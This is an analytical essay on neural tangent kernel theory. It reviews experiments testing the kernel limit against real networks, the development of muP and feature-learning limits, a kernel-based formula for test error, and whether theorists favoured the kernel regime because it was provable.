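A learner that can change its features needs to find only the 100 numbers that specify u and then fit a curve in one variable. The counting argument does not guarantee that gradient descent will find those numbers, but the non-lazy networks generalized well in Chizat and colleagues' imitation experiment, which also had 100 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

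This result concerns the kernel limit, so it cannot show whether a given real network is near that limit. It supports the narrower charge that kernel theory fails to explain the benefit of feature learning, because that benefit does not exist under the theory. Its importance for natural data is less clear, because photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, so a kernel has fewer patterns to fit with the same number of examples.

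### How fast error falls with more data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, looked for the same disadvantage in real image classifiers. They measured how fast test error falls as the training set grows, rather than comparing accuracies at a single size, because the ranking of two methods may change with more data. Test error often follows a power law, proportional to m^(−β) for m training examples, and a larger β means that the learner makes better use of extra data.

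Their main task was to distinguish dogs from horses in realistic artificial images. They trained a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer and compared it with the NTK of the same network at initialization and the NTK of its infinitely wide version. All three used the same optimizer. The network used the kernel parametrization so that it would provably approach the infinite-width kernel as its width grew.

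| Learner | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Finite network's kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The difference persisted under large changes to the set-up. β was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, still well above the kernel's value. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite kernel. The same happened when the task was to decide whether the digit in a photograph was odd or even, for which widths up to 4,096 could be tested. The networks thus approached the limit that the theorem describes as they widened, but the best ones were still far from it.

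Vyas and colleagues provide the most careful evidence that kernel predictions are false for real networks, at least for how error falls with more data. They chose the parametrization that favours the kernel and checked that the result held for more than one width and learning rate. They tested only two binary image-classification tasks, and say that other data and architectures may behave differently.

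They also extracted the NTK at the end of training and fitted it to the same training data. It performed almost as well as the network, so the change in the kernel accounts for nearly all of the network's advantage. But a kernel taken from a network trained on a fixed number of images fell behind the network as the data grew. The kernel also kept improving through most of training, rather than stabilizing after a few passes through the data as earlier work had suggested. The fixed kernel described the network well only for about the first 140 steps, roughly half of one pass.

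Theories that add corrections to the kernel limit usually let the kernel change but hold constant some quantity further along the chain of equations. Vyas and colleagues found that these quantities also changed substantially, and that models built from their initial values could not match the network.

### Did the promised practical benefits appear?

If practical networks were close to the kernel regime, engineers could benefit from it. Wenger and colleagues tested three possible benefits, using networks that were wide by practical standards.

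Near the kernel regime the loss becomes almost quadratic, so natural gradient descent should converge quickly. A theorem guarantees fast convergence if the gradients change little within a certain distance of the starting weights. Wenger and colleagues computed a measure of this change, which must stay below ½ for the theorem to apply. On a toy problem with 16 training examples, it was still above ½ at a width of ten million. For a convolutional network trained on 400 images, it was many orders of magnitude too large. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so natural gradient descent may still converge quickly in these cases, even though the theorem does not guarantee it.

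Kernel theory was also expected to improve estimates of uncertainty. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action, so it must balance trying uncertain actions against repeating good ones. Some algorithms use kernel theory to set how much to explore. In Wenger and colleagues' tests, this made the program explore far too much, and it often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant amount of exploration worked better, and the original experiments with one of these algorithms had also used a constant instead of the value its theory recommended.

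The last was less forgetting of earlier tasks. Networks that learn several tasks in sequence tend to forget earlier ones, and previous experiments had suggested that wide networks forget less because their weights hardly move. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a network with one hidden layer. In deeper convolutional networks, forgetting decreased with width only when they stopped training early, mainly because the networks had then learned less. When they trained each task to high accuracy, extra width did not help, and the weights still moved a long way.

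These results count against using kernel theory to justify algorithms for ordinary architectures. Wenger and colleagues did not test feature-learning limits, and they say that much wider networks might still fit the theory.

The design of a more recent test does not fully support the conclusion drawn from it. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer on simulated data with 15 input dimensions. According to Arora and colleagues' theorem, a sufficiently wide and fully trained network should predict like kernel regression with the NTK. The networks' typical error was 0.21 with one hidden layer and 0.19 with two, against 0.06 for most of the NTK variants. Liu and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not hold well in practice.

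But Liu and colleagues generated the data from a random process defined by the NTK, which makes regression with that kernel the best possible predictor on average, so the networks could at best match it. They trained for a fixed number of passes and report no training loss, so the networks may not have finished learning the patterns with small eigenvalues. They also count it against the theorem that a kernel describing untrained networks predicted as well as the NTK. Yet regression with that kernel also uses the training targets, so the similar errors may mean only that the two kernels are similar on these data.

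### What the kernel could still explain

NTK theory does explain some of how deep networks behave. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* measured how well a task aligns with a network's NTK at initialization, meaning how much of the target is made up of patterns with large eigenvalues. Across a diverse set of tasks, this alignment generally predicted which ones were harder for deep networks to learn. The linearized model could therefore rank tasks by difficulty correctly even where it performed worse than the network.

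Researchers still use the kernel in this way. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it as a diagnostic tool and mentions studies that apply the NTK of finite networks to transfer learning and the search for better architectures. These uses do not require the kernel to stay constant throughout training, so most of the evidence from Vyas and Wenger and their colleagues does not count against them.

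The kernel limit can also give the wrong answer about real networks. *Is deeper better?* (2020) compared networks with one and seven hidden layers. At very small learning rates, where the test error approached that of the NTK, the deeper network generalized better, but the shallow one did better when each network had its best learning rate. The paper therefore recommends studying the feature-learning regime to understand depth.

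### From the kernel limit to feature learning

Greg Yang and Edward Hu reframed the dispute in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They considered every parametrization that multiplies each layer's weights, their initial spread and the learning rate by some power of the width. They excluded those under which the network's values blow up as it widens and those under which its output does not change during training. They proved that each of the rest leads to either the kernel regime or feature learning, but not both. The kernel parametrization leads to the kernel regime, while muP and the mean-field scaling for networks with one hidden layer (c = 1/n in the one-input model) lead to feature learning.

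*On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) explains how muP gets every layer to learn features. muP scales each layer's weight updates so that they change the next layer's values by an amount that does not depend on width.

The standard parametrization shows why the learning rate has to be part of the rule. Vyas and colleagues count it among the parametrizations that lead to kernels, whereas *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) says that the kernel stays constant only under a parametrization rarely used in practice and keeps evolving under the standard one. Both can be right, because the standard parametrization does not fix how the learning rate depends on width. If the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to width, the network approaches the kernel regime. If it stays the same, each step changes the output more in wider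 networks, and there is no stable limit.

After Yang and Hu's classification, critics could no longer blame the lack of feature learning on infinite width itself, but theorists who chose the kernel limit needed a reason to prefer it to a limit in which features change. Many moved on from the kernel limit. By 2022, *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* began by asking how training can make each neuron move farther than that limit allows.

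These results don't show that the earlier effort was misallocated. The experiments on width, data and forgetting show where kernel predictions fail, and *Is deeper better?* gives a concrete reason to study another regime for one question, but none of them compares kernel research with what the same people would otherwise have done. That comparison depends on whether researchers could have developed the feature-learning limits as soon without the kernel work, and on whether reviewers rewarded theorems about the kernel limit for being provable rather than informative.

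## The defence of kernel-limit research as a stepping stone

A defender of kernel-limit research can accept that practical networks often train outside the kernel regime and still argue that the research was worthwhile because of what it led to. The strongest version of this defence is that the kernel limit was the first solvable account of how deep networks train, that researchers worked out what feature learning is by seeing what this account lacked, and that its mathematical tools remained useful after the limit lost favour.

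The claim that the kernel limit came first needs a qualification, because Simon and colleagues describe a 2014 solution by Andrew Saxe and others for the training of deep linear networks. That solution required specially chosen initial weights and uncorrelated inputs. The kernel limit came four years later, but it covered deep networks with nonlinearities and ordinary random weights. The rest of the defence depends on how much the kernel limit contributed to later work, of which muP is the best-known example.

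### From frozen features to muP

The kernel limit let researchers state exactly what a network without feature learning cannot do. Engineers often pretrain a network on a large dataset, discard its output layer, and train a new one for a different task. The new layer's predictions depend on the hidden features only through the inner products of those features for pairs of inputs. In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves these inner products unchanged, so it has no effect on the new task. Yang and Hu prove in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that pretraining brings no benefit even if one then trains the whole network on the new task.

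They illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The lists for American cities and states looked random in the kernel limit, but in the muP limit the cities and states formed separate groups. The muP limit also outperformed finite networks on a test of word analogies, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider.

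To find muP, Yang and Hu asked how much each layer can change without making the network's values explode. The answer depends on a difference between random and trained weights, which Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* explains. A neuron in a wide layer adds up n terms. At the start of training, the terms are independent with mean zero, so they mostly cancel and the sum grows as √n. Gradient descent changes the weights in a direction that depends on the incoming values, so the terms it adds tend to have the same sign and their sum grows as n, which for 10,000 neurons means a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

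The simplest network that shows the consequences is linear and has two hidden layers. The first hidden layer has values hⱼ. An n × n matrix W turns these into the values of the second hidden layer, and output weights Vᵢ combine those into the output. Under the standard initialization, each hⱼ is of order 1 and each Vᵢ is of order 1/√n, which keeps the output at order 1 for every width. Suppose the error is 1 and we update only W, by one gradient step with learning rate η. The derivative of the output with respect to Wᵢⱼ is Vᵢhⱼ, so the step changes neuron i of the second hidden layer by

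ηVᵢ Σⱼ hⱼ² ≈ ηnVᵢ

which is of order η√n. It changes the output by

η Σᵢ Vᵢ² Σⱼ hⱼ² ≈ ηn

The table gives the typical size of both changes for n = 10,000.

| Output | Learning rate | Change in the output | Change in each neuron of the second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Standard | 1/√n | 100 | 1 |
| Standard | 1/n | 1 | 0.01 |
| Divided by √n | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the standard rule, a learning rate large enough to change the neurons by a useful amount makes the output explode as the width grows, while one small enough to keep the output finite makes the neurons stop changing. Dividing the output by √n solves the problem for this layer. The first hidden layer still changes by only about 1/n, so muP also multiplies its weight updates by n. Yang and Hu prove that, within the family of rules they studied, muP is the only stable one under which every layer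 changes as much as the width allows. They checked part of the derivation on CIFAR-10, where the largest usable learning rate shrank in proportion to 1/width under the standard parametrization and stayed constant under muP.

Pehlevan and Bordelon derive muP by keeping the requirements that the kernel parametrization already meets and adding that the hidden values must also change at a finite speed. In Karkada's terms, this sets the exponent r to ½. In the resulting theory, the NTK still determines how the output changes, but it evolves during training.

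### Tuning a large model on a small one

muP became useful in practice because of hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Finding good values usually means training the network many times, which is too expensive for the largest models. If a family of networks approaches a limit in which every layer keeps learning, the best hyperparameters should also settle down as the networks grow. One could then find them on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

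*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang and colleagues, tested this idea. They first extended muP from plain gradient descent to Adam, an optimizer that most language models use and that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model once. In another test, they tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The resulting model beat BERT-large's published results, and the search used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once.

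These results show that muP works, but not that the limit explains why. As Simon and colleagues point out, the theory predicts that the best settings converge eventually, but the method is useful only if they converge at widths that are practical to train.

muP is nevertheless the strongest evidence that infinite-width theory can pay off. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong, calls it perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory and adds that some would call it the only one. The essay gives the credit mainly to research on feature learning and signal propagation. It describes the NTK work as beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn".

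### A formula for test error

The kernel limit also led to a theory of generalization that owes nothing to muP. The eigenvalues of a kernel's patterns, which set how fast gradient descent learns each one, also determine the average error on new data, as Arthur Jacot, Abdulkadir Canatar and others worked out around 2020. Write λᵢ for the eigenvalue of pattern i. For m training examples without noise, one first finds the number κ that satisfies

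Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = m

On average, kernel regression then recovers a fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of pattern i. These fractions add up to m, so a thousand examples can teach the equivalent of a thousand complete patterns. The kernel spreads this total over all its patterns and favours those with large eigenvalues. If vᵢ is the size of pattern i in the target, the expected squared error on new inputs is

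m/(m − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

The sum on the right measures what the kernel has failed to learn. The factor in front of it, which is always greater than 1, accounts for the extra error from fitting the unlearned part of the training answers with the wrong patterns. The derivation treats the patterns' values on random inputs as independent random numbers, an assumption much like the Gaussian universality proved for random features.

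For example, with inputs in 100 dimensions, a kernel might divide its weight equally between the 100 linear patterns and the 5,049 quadratic ones. Each linear pattern then has an eigenvalue of 1/100, and each quadratic one 1/5,049. The formula gives the following values, with errors as a percentage of the target's variance.

| Training examples | Fraction learned, linear patterns | Fraction learned, quadratic patterns | Test error, linear target | Test error, quadratic target |
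|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 1% | 45% | 115% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 18% | 0.9% | 89% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 77% | 0.02% | 23% |

The kernel learns linear patterns first and needs thousands of examples to learn quadratic ones. With 100 examples and a quadratic target, it does worse than always predicting zero, because it fits linear patterns to the quadratic structure in the data.

The formula also accounts for double descent, a phenomenon that puzzled many researchers, in which test error gets worse as the dataset grows and then improves again. If the training answers contain noise, the factor in front multiplies the noise too. In this example, the factor is 1.3 for 1,000 examples and 4.5 for 4,000, and it grows without bound as the number of examples approaches 5,149, the total number of patterns. Test error on noisy data can therefore rise as the dataset approaches that size and fall beyond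 it. Researchers also see double descent in neural networks.

Simon and colleagues reproduce a comparison from 2023 in which predictions of this kind closely match measured test errors. They consider the linearized theory accurate for arbitrary targets if it accounts for the structure of the input data. The match holds for networks trained in the kernel regime. Networks that learn features often need fewer examples than the formula predicts.

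Part of the theory is older than the kernel limit. Saxe's deep linear networks already learned one pattern at a time, starting with those most strongly represented in the data. In the kernel limit, though, the error in every pattern decays exponentially from the start of training, while in a deep linear network with small initial weights, a pattern stays almost unlearned for a while and is then learned quickly. Statisticians had also derived power laws for the error of kernel regression by 2007. The NTK gave researchers a reason to apply such results to neural networks, and it let them calculate which patterns a given architecture favours.

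### Fine-tuning and data attribution

The kernel is still used for large language models, though for narrower purposes than its early supporters had hoped. One is fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions. The model already performs well, so its weights may not need to change much, and a linear approximation is accurate when the changes are small. Simon and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear.

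Data attribution is the task of identifying which training examples were responsible for a prediction. Kernel regression allows this to be done exactly, because every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. For a large network, researchers can linearize the trained model and use its neural tangent kernel (NTK) to estimate each example's influence without retraining. In 2026 Simon and colleagues listed this method among the "local theories" that help practitioners even though nobody can explain a whole language model.

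Both uses support the claim that the tools have stayed useful longer than the limit, but neither depends on infinite width. They rely on the kernel of a finite network that has already been trained. That network learned its features during training, which cannot happen in the kernel limit. By Yang and Hu's theorem, pretraining in that limit would have done nothing for the fine-tuned model. The success of both uses is therefore due to linearization, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach had shown to work for models of any size.

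### Would muP have arrived without the NTK?

A defender also has to consider what theorists could have built without the kernel limit. In 2018, the same year as the NTK, several groups published the mean-field limit of networks with one hidden layer. This limit describes the neurons by a probability distribution that evolves during training, and it allows the networks to learn features. Yang and Hu show that it is equivalent to muP for one hidden layer, so in that case theorists found the feature-learning limit without first seeing the kernel limit fail.

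According to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, it was unclear for a few years how to extend the mean-field approach beyond two layers of weights. Yang and Hu list several extensions to deeper networks from that period, but these did not use the usual random initialization. Some gave the weights between hidden layers a typical size of 1/n instead of 1/√n. A neuron that adds n independent terms of that size receives a signal of about 1/√n, which shrinks to zero as the network widens, and the network's output then stays at its initial value.

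Another group already knew how to treat such layers at the start of training. In 2016 and 2017, Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and others, many of them at Google Brain, studied signal propagation in wide random networks. Because the neurons' inputs are Gaussian, the researchers could calculate how signals grow or shrink from layer to layer, and how gradients do so travelling backwards. This supplied most of the calculations needed for the NTK of an untrained network, because the kernel is a sum over layers, and each term multiplies a similarity between forward signals by a similarity between backward gradients.

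Tensor Programs, the method that Yang and Hu used to derive the muP limit, generalizes this approach. It represents any computation in a network, including training, as a series of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each neuron separately. The Master Theorem then gives the distribution of the neurons' values at infinite width. According to the LessWrong essay, the signal-propagation papers contained special cases of this theorem, and Yang worked with Schoenholz before developing the general version.

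The general version had to solve a problem that arises only after training has begun. Gradient descent sends signals forward through the matrix W and backward through its transpose Wᵀ, so after one step the earlier layers depend on W. Consider what happens to a list of numbers z that passes through Wᵀ and then W, when the entries of W are independent with variance 1/n. Entry i of the result includes the term

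zᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

The sum is close to 1, so the result contains an extra copy of z. If the two matrices were independent, the sum would average to zero. One can safely treat them as independent in calculations about an untrained network, including that of the NTK. Doing so in a feature-learning limit gives the wrong answer, and Tensor Programs keeps track of the extra terms. The kernel limit therefore did not supply the hardest part of the method. Yang and Hu instead compare that part to a similar correction in message-passing algorithms, which come from statistical physics.

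A sceptic could say that the main components of muP came from outside the kernel wave. Feature learning at infinite width came from the mean-field papers, and the treatment of deep random networks came from signal propagation. The kernel wave may even have delayed their combination. Microsoft Research's post says that the dominance of NTK theory led many researchers to believe that wide networks cannot learn features, a belief that Yang and his collaborators then had to refute. The feature-learning paper also says that it was the original motivation for the Tensor Programs series. If so, Yang was already looking for a feature-learning limit while he was using Tensor Programs to study kernel limits.

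One defence of kernel-limit research is that the earlier papers in the series worked out the method on the Gaussian-process and NTK limits, which correspond to the first forward and backward passes of training. The muP paper then extended it to all later passes. In 2018 the NTK was also the only theory that followed deep nonlinear networks with standard random weights through all of training, so its lack of feature learning was a failure that theorists could prove and then try to remove. The kernel regime is one half of Yang and Hu's dichotomy, and Pehlevan and Bordelon's equations for deep feature learning still use an NTK to describe how the output evolves.

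Each answer is plausible for a different part of the research. Later work clearly builds on the original theorem and the calculation of the kernel. The long series of proofs that very wide networks reach zero training loss is harder to connect to muP, whose derivation compares the sizes of a few sums and uses none of those proofs. Defending "kernel research" as a whole gives much of the literature that followed the 2018 result credit that belongs to that result.

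### Hydrogen and the problem of hindsight

Simon and colleagues list kernel regression among the solvable models of deep learning, and give the hydrogen atom as one counterpart in physics. Physicists kept returning to hydrogen partly because small errors in their predictions about it pointed to better theories. Schrödinger's equation of 1926 gives hydrogen's energy levels to within a few parts in a hundred thousand, but misses a slight splitting of the spectral lines, which Dirac's equation of 1928 accounts for. Dirac's equation assigns exactly the same energy to two particular states, but in 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that their energies differ slightly, by less than a millionth of the energy needed to excite the atom. Physicists explained the difference with quantum electrodynamics.

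The feature-learning theory contains the kernel limit as a special case, just as Dirac's equation reduces to Schrödinger's for slow electrons. But the errors in Schrödinger's treatment of hydrogen were precise numbers that the next theory had to reproduce. The kernel limit's main failure was that it lacked feature learning altogether, which any feature-learning limit corrects to some extent. A closer parallel would be the measurements by Vyas and colleagues, in which extra data reduced a real network's error faster than the infinite-width kernel's. Anyone who derived the exponent for how the network's error falls with data would have learned from the kernel's error as Dirac learned from Schrödinger's. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict such exponents across realistic settings.

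The order of events proves little by itself, because every abandoned theory came before its successor. Supporters of phlogiston could defend it the same way, since it led chemists to study burning more carefully. Anyone who calls a theory a stepping stone has to identify something specific that the later theory took from it, such as a definition, a calculation or a measured failure. They also have to show that researchers could not have obtained the same thing about as easily from other work available at the time. The NTK's role in the equations for feature learning meets the first condition. The second is in doubt because the mean-field and signal-propagation papers might have served as well, and the published record is not enough to settle the question. Historians could learn more from the correspondence and drafts of the people who developed muP, which might show which results they were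 using.

The claim is also stronger if someone could have made it beforehand. Critics had pointed out the weakness of lazy training by the end of 2018. From then on, a theorist who valued the kernel limit as a stepping stone could have said what further work on it was supposed to reveal. The theorist could have made a good case for the theory of test error, because it turned the kernel limit into numerical predictions that researchers could compare with real networks. The case was weaker for another proof that gradient descent succeeds in the kernel regime at a somewhat smaller width, since it could reveal little about what happens outside that regime.

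## Whether theorists chose the kernel limit because it could be proved

By the end of 2018, critics had explained why lazy training was a poor model of successful networks, yet theorists kept publishing proofs about very wide networks for years. One explanation is the streetlight effect, in which researchers pick a problem because they have the tools to solve it, whether or not solving it will help them learn what they want to know. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he dropped them somewhere else, because the light is better there.

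The charge against work on the kernel limit is that conferences favour papers with theorems, so theorists who need publications drift towards settings where they can prove some. The kernel regime was such a setting, because a constant kernel turns training into a linear differential equation. Experiments on networks cannot confirm this claim about people's motives, which needs evidence about researchers and reviewers.

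### The "alchemy" exchange

The streetlight comparison came up in a public quarrel about deep learning six months before the kernel limit was introduced. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper on approximating kernel methods with random features. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes the best-known line of Rahimi's speech, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that researchers had many tricks that worked but little understanding of why.

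In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. Neural networks worked in practice, but their loss functions were not convex and nobody could guarantee that training would converge. According to LeCun, the field therefore abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of "provable" methods. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight "knowing you lost them someplace else".

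The two sides disagreed less than the quarrel suggests, since neither wanted theorems for their own sake. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which clarifies the talk, puts "better empiricism" ahead of more mathematical theory.

LeCun's history is one participant's account, and kernel methods had practical advantages when datasets and computers were small. But kernel methods were among the methods that had displaced neural networks. In June 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that infinitely wide networks, under one scaling, behave like kernel methods. Someone who accepts LeCun's account would see this result as a way for theorists to study neural networks while keeping to problems where they could prove theorems.

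Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, describes what earlier theory left out in an interview for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues. When he was a graduate student, theorists talked as though all of machine learning happened in the learning algorithm. Practitioners said that one great hand-made feature was worth more than any difference between algorithms, but nobody had a satisfying theory of features. The kernel limit has the same gap, because it freezes a network's features at their random starting values.

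### What reviewers reward

In July 2018, a month after the NTK paper appeared, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticized "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers rather than to clarify. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that one of his papers needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of the practice, but knew that even equations that are hard to decipher tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth.

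Lipton and Steinhardt also describe spurious theorems, which lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. One of their examples is a theorem in the paper that introduced the Adam optimizer. It concerned convergence on convex problems, although the method was meant for non-convex ones, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Steinhardt admits that one of his own papers includes a similar theorem. The two suggest rapid growth of the field, too few experienced reviewers and poor incentives as possible causes, but they call all of this speculation.

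This is testimony from insiders that reviewers reward mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about whether the reward changes what theorists study. An author can add a spurious theorem to a finished paper without changing its subject, whereas the theorems about wide networks were the main results of their papers, and their assumptions were stated openly.

Simon and colleagues come closer to making this charge against theorists. They advise newcomers to prefer simplicity to technical complexity, and warn that reviewers may disagree because the conference system "tends to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity". Simon's coauthors include Arthur Jacot, the first author of the NTK paper. But the remark appears in an advice section without data, and researchers who have had simple papers rejected have a motive to believe it.

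There is little measured evidence. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) collected 14,700 papers and 10,700 reviews, and found that papers with an appendix were more likely to be accepted. Theorists put proofs in appendices, but experimenters put extra results there, and careful authors may write more appendices. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) assembled 28,358 submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and counted the equations in each. Submissions grew from 490 in 2017 to 8,629 in 2025, which fits Lipton and Steinhardt's worry that the field is outgrowing its reviewers.

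Even a strong link between the number of equations in a paper and its acceptance would not show that theorists chose the kernel limit because they could prove results about it. Counting equations does not distinguish a theorem about an unrealistic network from a calculation that correctly predicts an experiment. It also cannot show what the same authors would have studied if reviewers had cared less about proofs.

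Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on the explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. One of the exploration algorithms that Wenger and colleagues tested fails this check, because its original experiments used a constant instead of the theoretical value.

### An earlier case: generalization bounds

Theorists had been through something similar with generalization bounds, which guarantee that a model's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most a certain amount. The simplest bound applies to a learner that chooses from a finite set of functions H, using m independent training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, every function in the set satisfies

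test error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln 100)/(2m)]

where |H| is the number of functions. For a million functions and 50,000 examples, the last term is 1.4 percentage points, which is a useful guarantee. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can be set in 2^32,000,000 ways. The last term is then about 1,490 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is true but empty.

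*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on LessWrong, describes cautious optimism in early 2016 that a better measure of complexity would solve the problem. Some theorists measured the size of the weights instead of counting functions. Others, including Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, showed that if training takes sufficiently few and small steps, removing one example hardly changes the result.

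Later that year Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on random labels. On CIFAR-10, the networks still reached almost zero training loss and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. They also memorized images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network learned to give the random label for 95.2% of its training images. Standard methods for preventing overfitting did not stop the memorization.

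CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that fits random training labels is wrong on about 90% of new images, and the gap between its test and training error is about 90 percentage points. A bound on this gap that depends only on the network and the training procedure has the same value for random labels as for true ones. To be correct for random labels, that value must be at least about 90 points, so the bound cannot guarantee that a network trained on true labels will do better than guessing.

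The experiment especially undermined Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how closely the functions in a class can match random labels on average. Zhang and colleagues had more or less measured it and found it close to its maximum. Bounds that take the data into account can avoid this problem. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another of the researchers in Goldblum and colleagues' interviews, points to several such bounds that are non-vacuous for modern networks.

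The case gives the streetlight charge some support. Theorists had kept a framework from the 1980s because it produced theorems, and a simple experiment showed that a large family of those theorems could not explain what they were meant to explain. However, Hardt and Recht helped run the experiment, which undermined a bound they had proved the year before, so their interest in provable results did not keep them from testing one.

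Zhang and colleagues also gave theorists a reason, unrelated to publishing, to study kernels. They found that linear regression with more parameters than examples could generalize well too, and the LessWrong essay notes that learning theory could not explain this either. When a puzzle already appears in a linear model, it makes sense to solve it there first. The kernel limit connected such models to neural networks and led to a formula for their test error.

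The kernel limit also had an advantage over the bounds, because it predicts a particular error, which an experiment can show to be wrong. Measurements on real data rarely contradict a loose bound, since an upper bound of 90% is compatible with a measured error of 5%.

### Reasons to start with what is solvable

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, replies to LeCun. It agrees that engineers should not restrict themselves to methods that theorists understand. But it argues that someone who wants to understand the subject, with no particular practical goal, can sensibly start with problems that existing theory can handle and extend the theory from there. Work on solvable problems also accumulates more easily, because later researchers can check a solution and build on it.

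Preetum Nakkiran, who had measured the kernel limit's failures with Vyas and Bansal the year before, cites Boyle's law as a precedent in Goldblum and colleagues' collection. The law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, was inexact and long lacked a physical justification, yet it was a stepping stone to thermodynamics. But Boyle's law came from measurements, and Nakkiran uses it to argue for less rigour, warning that insisting on full proofs would keep researchers from studying many real phenomena. His example is a good defence of incomplete theories, but not of choosing a setting because it allows proofs.

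Extending what can already be proved does not always work, either. In the discussion below the LessWrong essay, its writer gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who used nineteenth-century physics to calculate that the sun was about 20 million years old. Biologists had evidence that it was far older. More work with the same physics would not have corrected the figure, because Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or relativity. By the same reasoning, a theorist could keep improving proofs within the kernel regime without learning how features change, because features are fixed in that regime by definition.

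Another reply is that a theorist's motives do not affect whether a theorem is true or whether it applies to a given network. This is correct for any single result, but motives matter more when judging the literature as a whole. If theorists choose settings in which they can prove things, a large number of theorems about the kernel regime is no evidence that practical networks are in it.

Deep learning theorists can at least check easily whether results from a solvable case transfer to real networks. A theorist who has solved a model of training can often train a small real network the same day, while a physicist with a theory about energies that no accelerator can reach may wait decades for a test. Simon and colleagues point out that every weight and gradient can be measured, and they recommend including experiments in every paper if possible. Starting with a solvable case is therefore a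 small risk, provided that someone checks early whether its results transfer and theorists act on the answer.

### How soon theorists tested the limit

The dates on which the main papers first appeared online show how quickly that happened.

| Date | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler | Theorem that the NTK stays constant |
| October and November 2018 | Du and colleagues; Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | Proofs that very wide networks reach zero training loss |
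| December 2018 | Chizat and Bach, later joined by Oyallon | First prominent criticism of lazy training |
| February and April 2019 | Lee, Xiao and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | Comparisons with finite networks |
| April 2019 | Ghorbani and colleagues | Proofs that fixed features need many more examples |
| November 2020 | Yang and Hu | Feature-learning limit for deep networks |
| June 2022 | Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran | Measurements of how error falls with more data |

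Criticism of the kernel limit came six months after the original theorem and only weeks after the first convergence proofs for deep networks. The comparisons of 2019 were partly encouraging, so a theorist could reasonably have kept working with the limit then. None of this suggests that theorists refused to look beyond what they could prove.

It is less clear whether theorists dropped the limit when it failed. Some did, including Jacot, who has since endorsed the statement that it is probably the wrong limit to study. Others kept lowering the width that convergence proofs require, long after critics had explained why success in that regime might be weak evidence about ordinary training. Nobody published careful measurements like those of Vyas and colleagues for four years, although the experiment needed only small networks and two-class image problems and could have been run from the start.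 That delay is the best evidence that theorists chose the limit because they could prove things about it.

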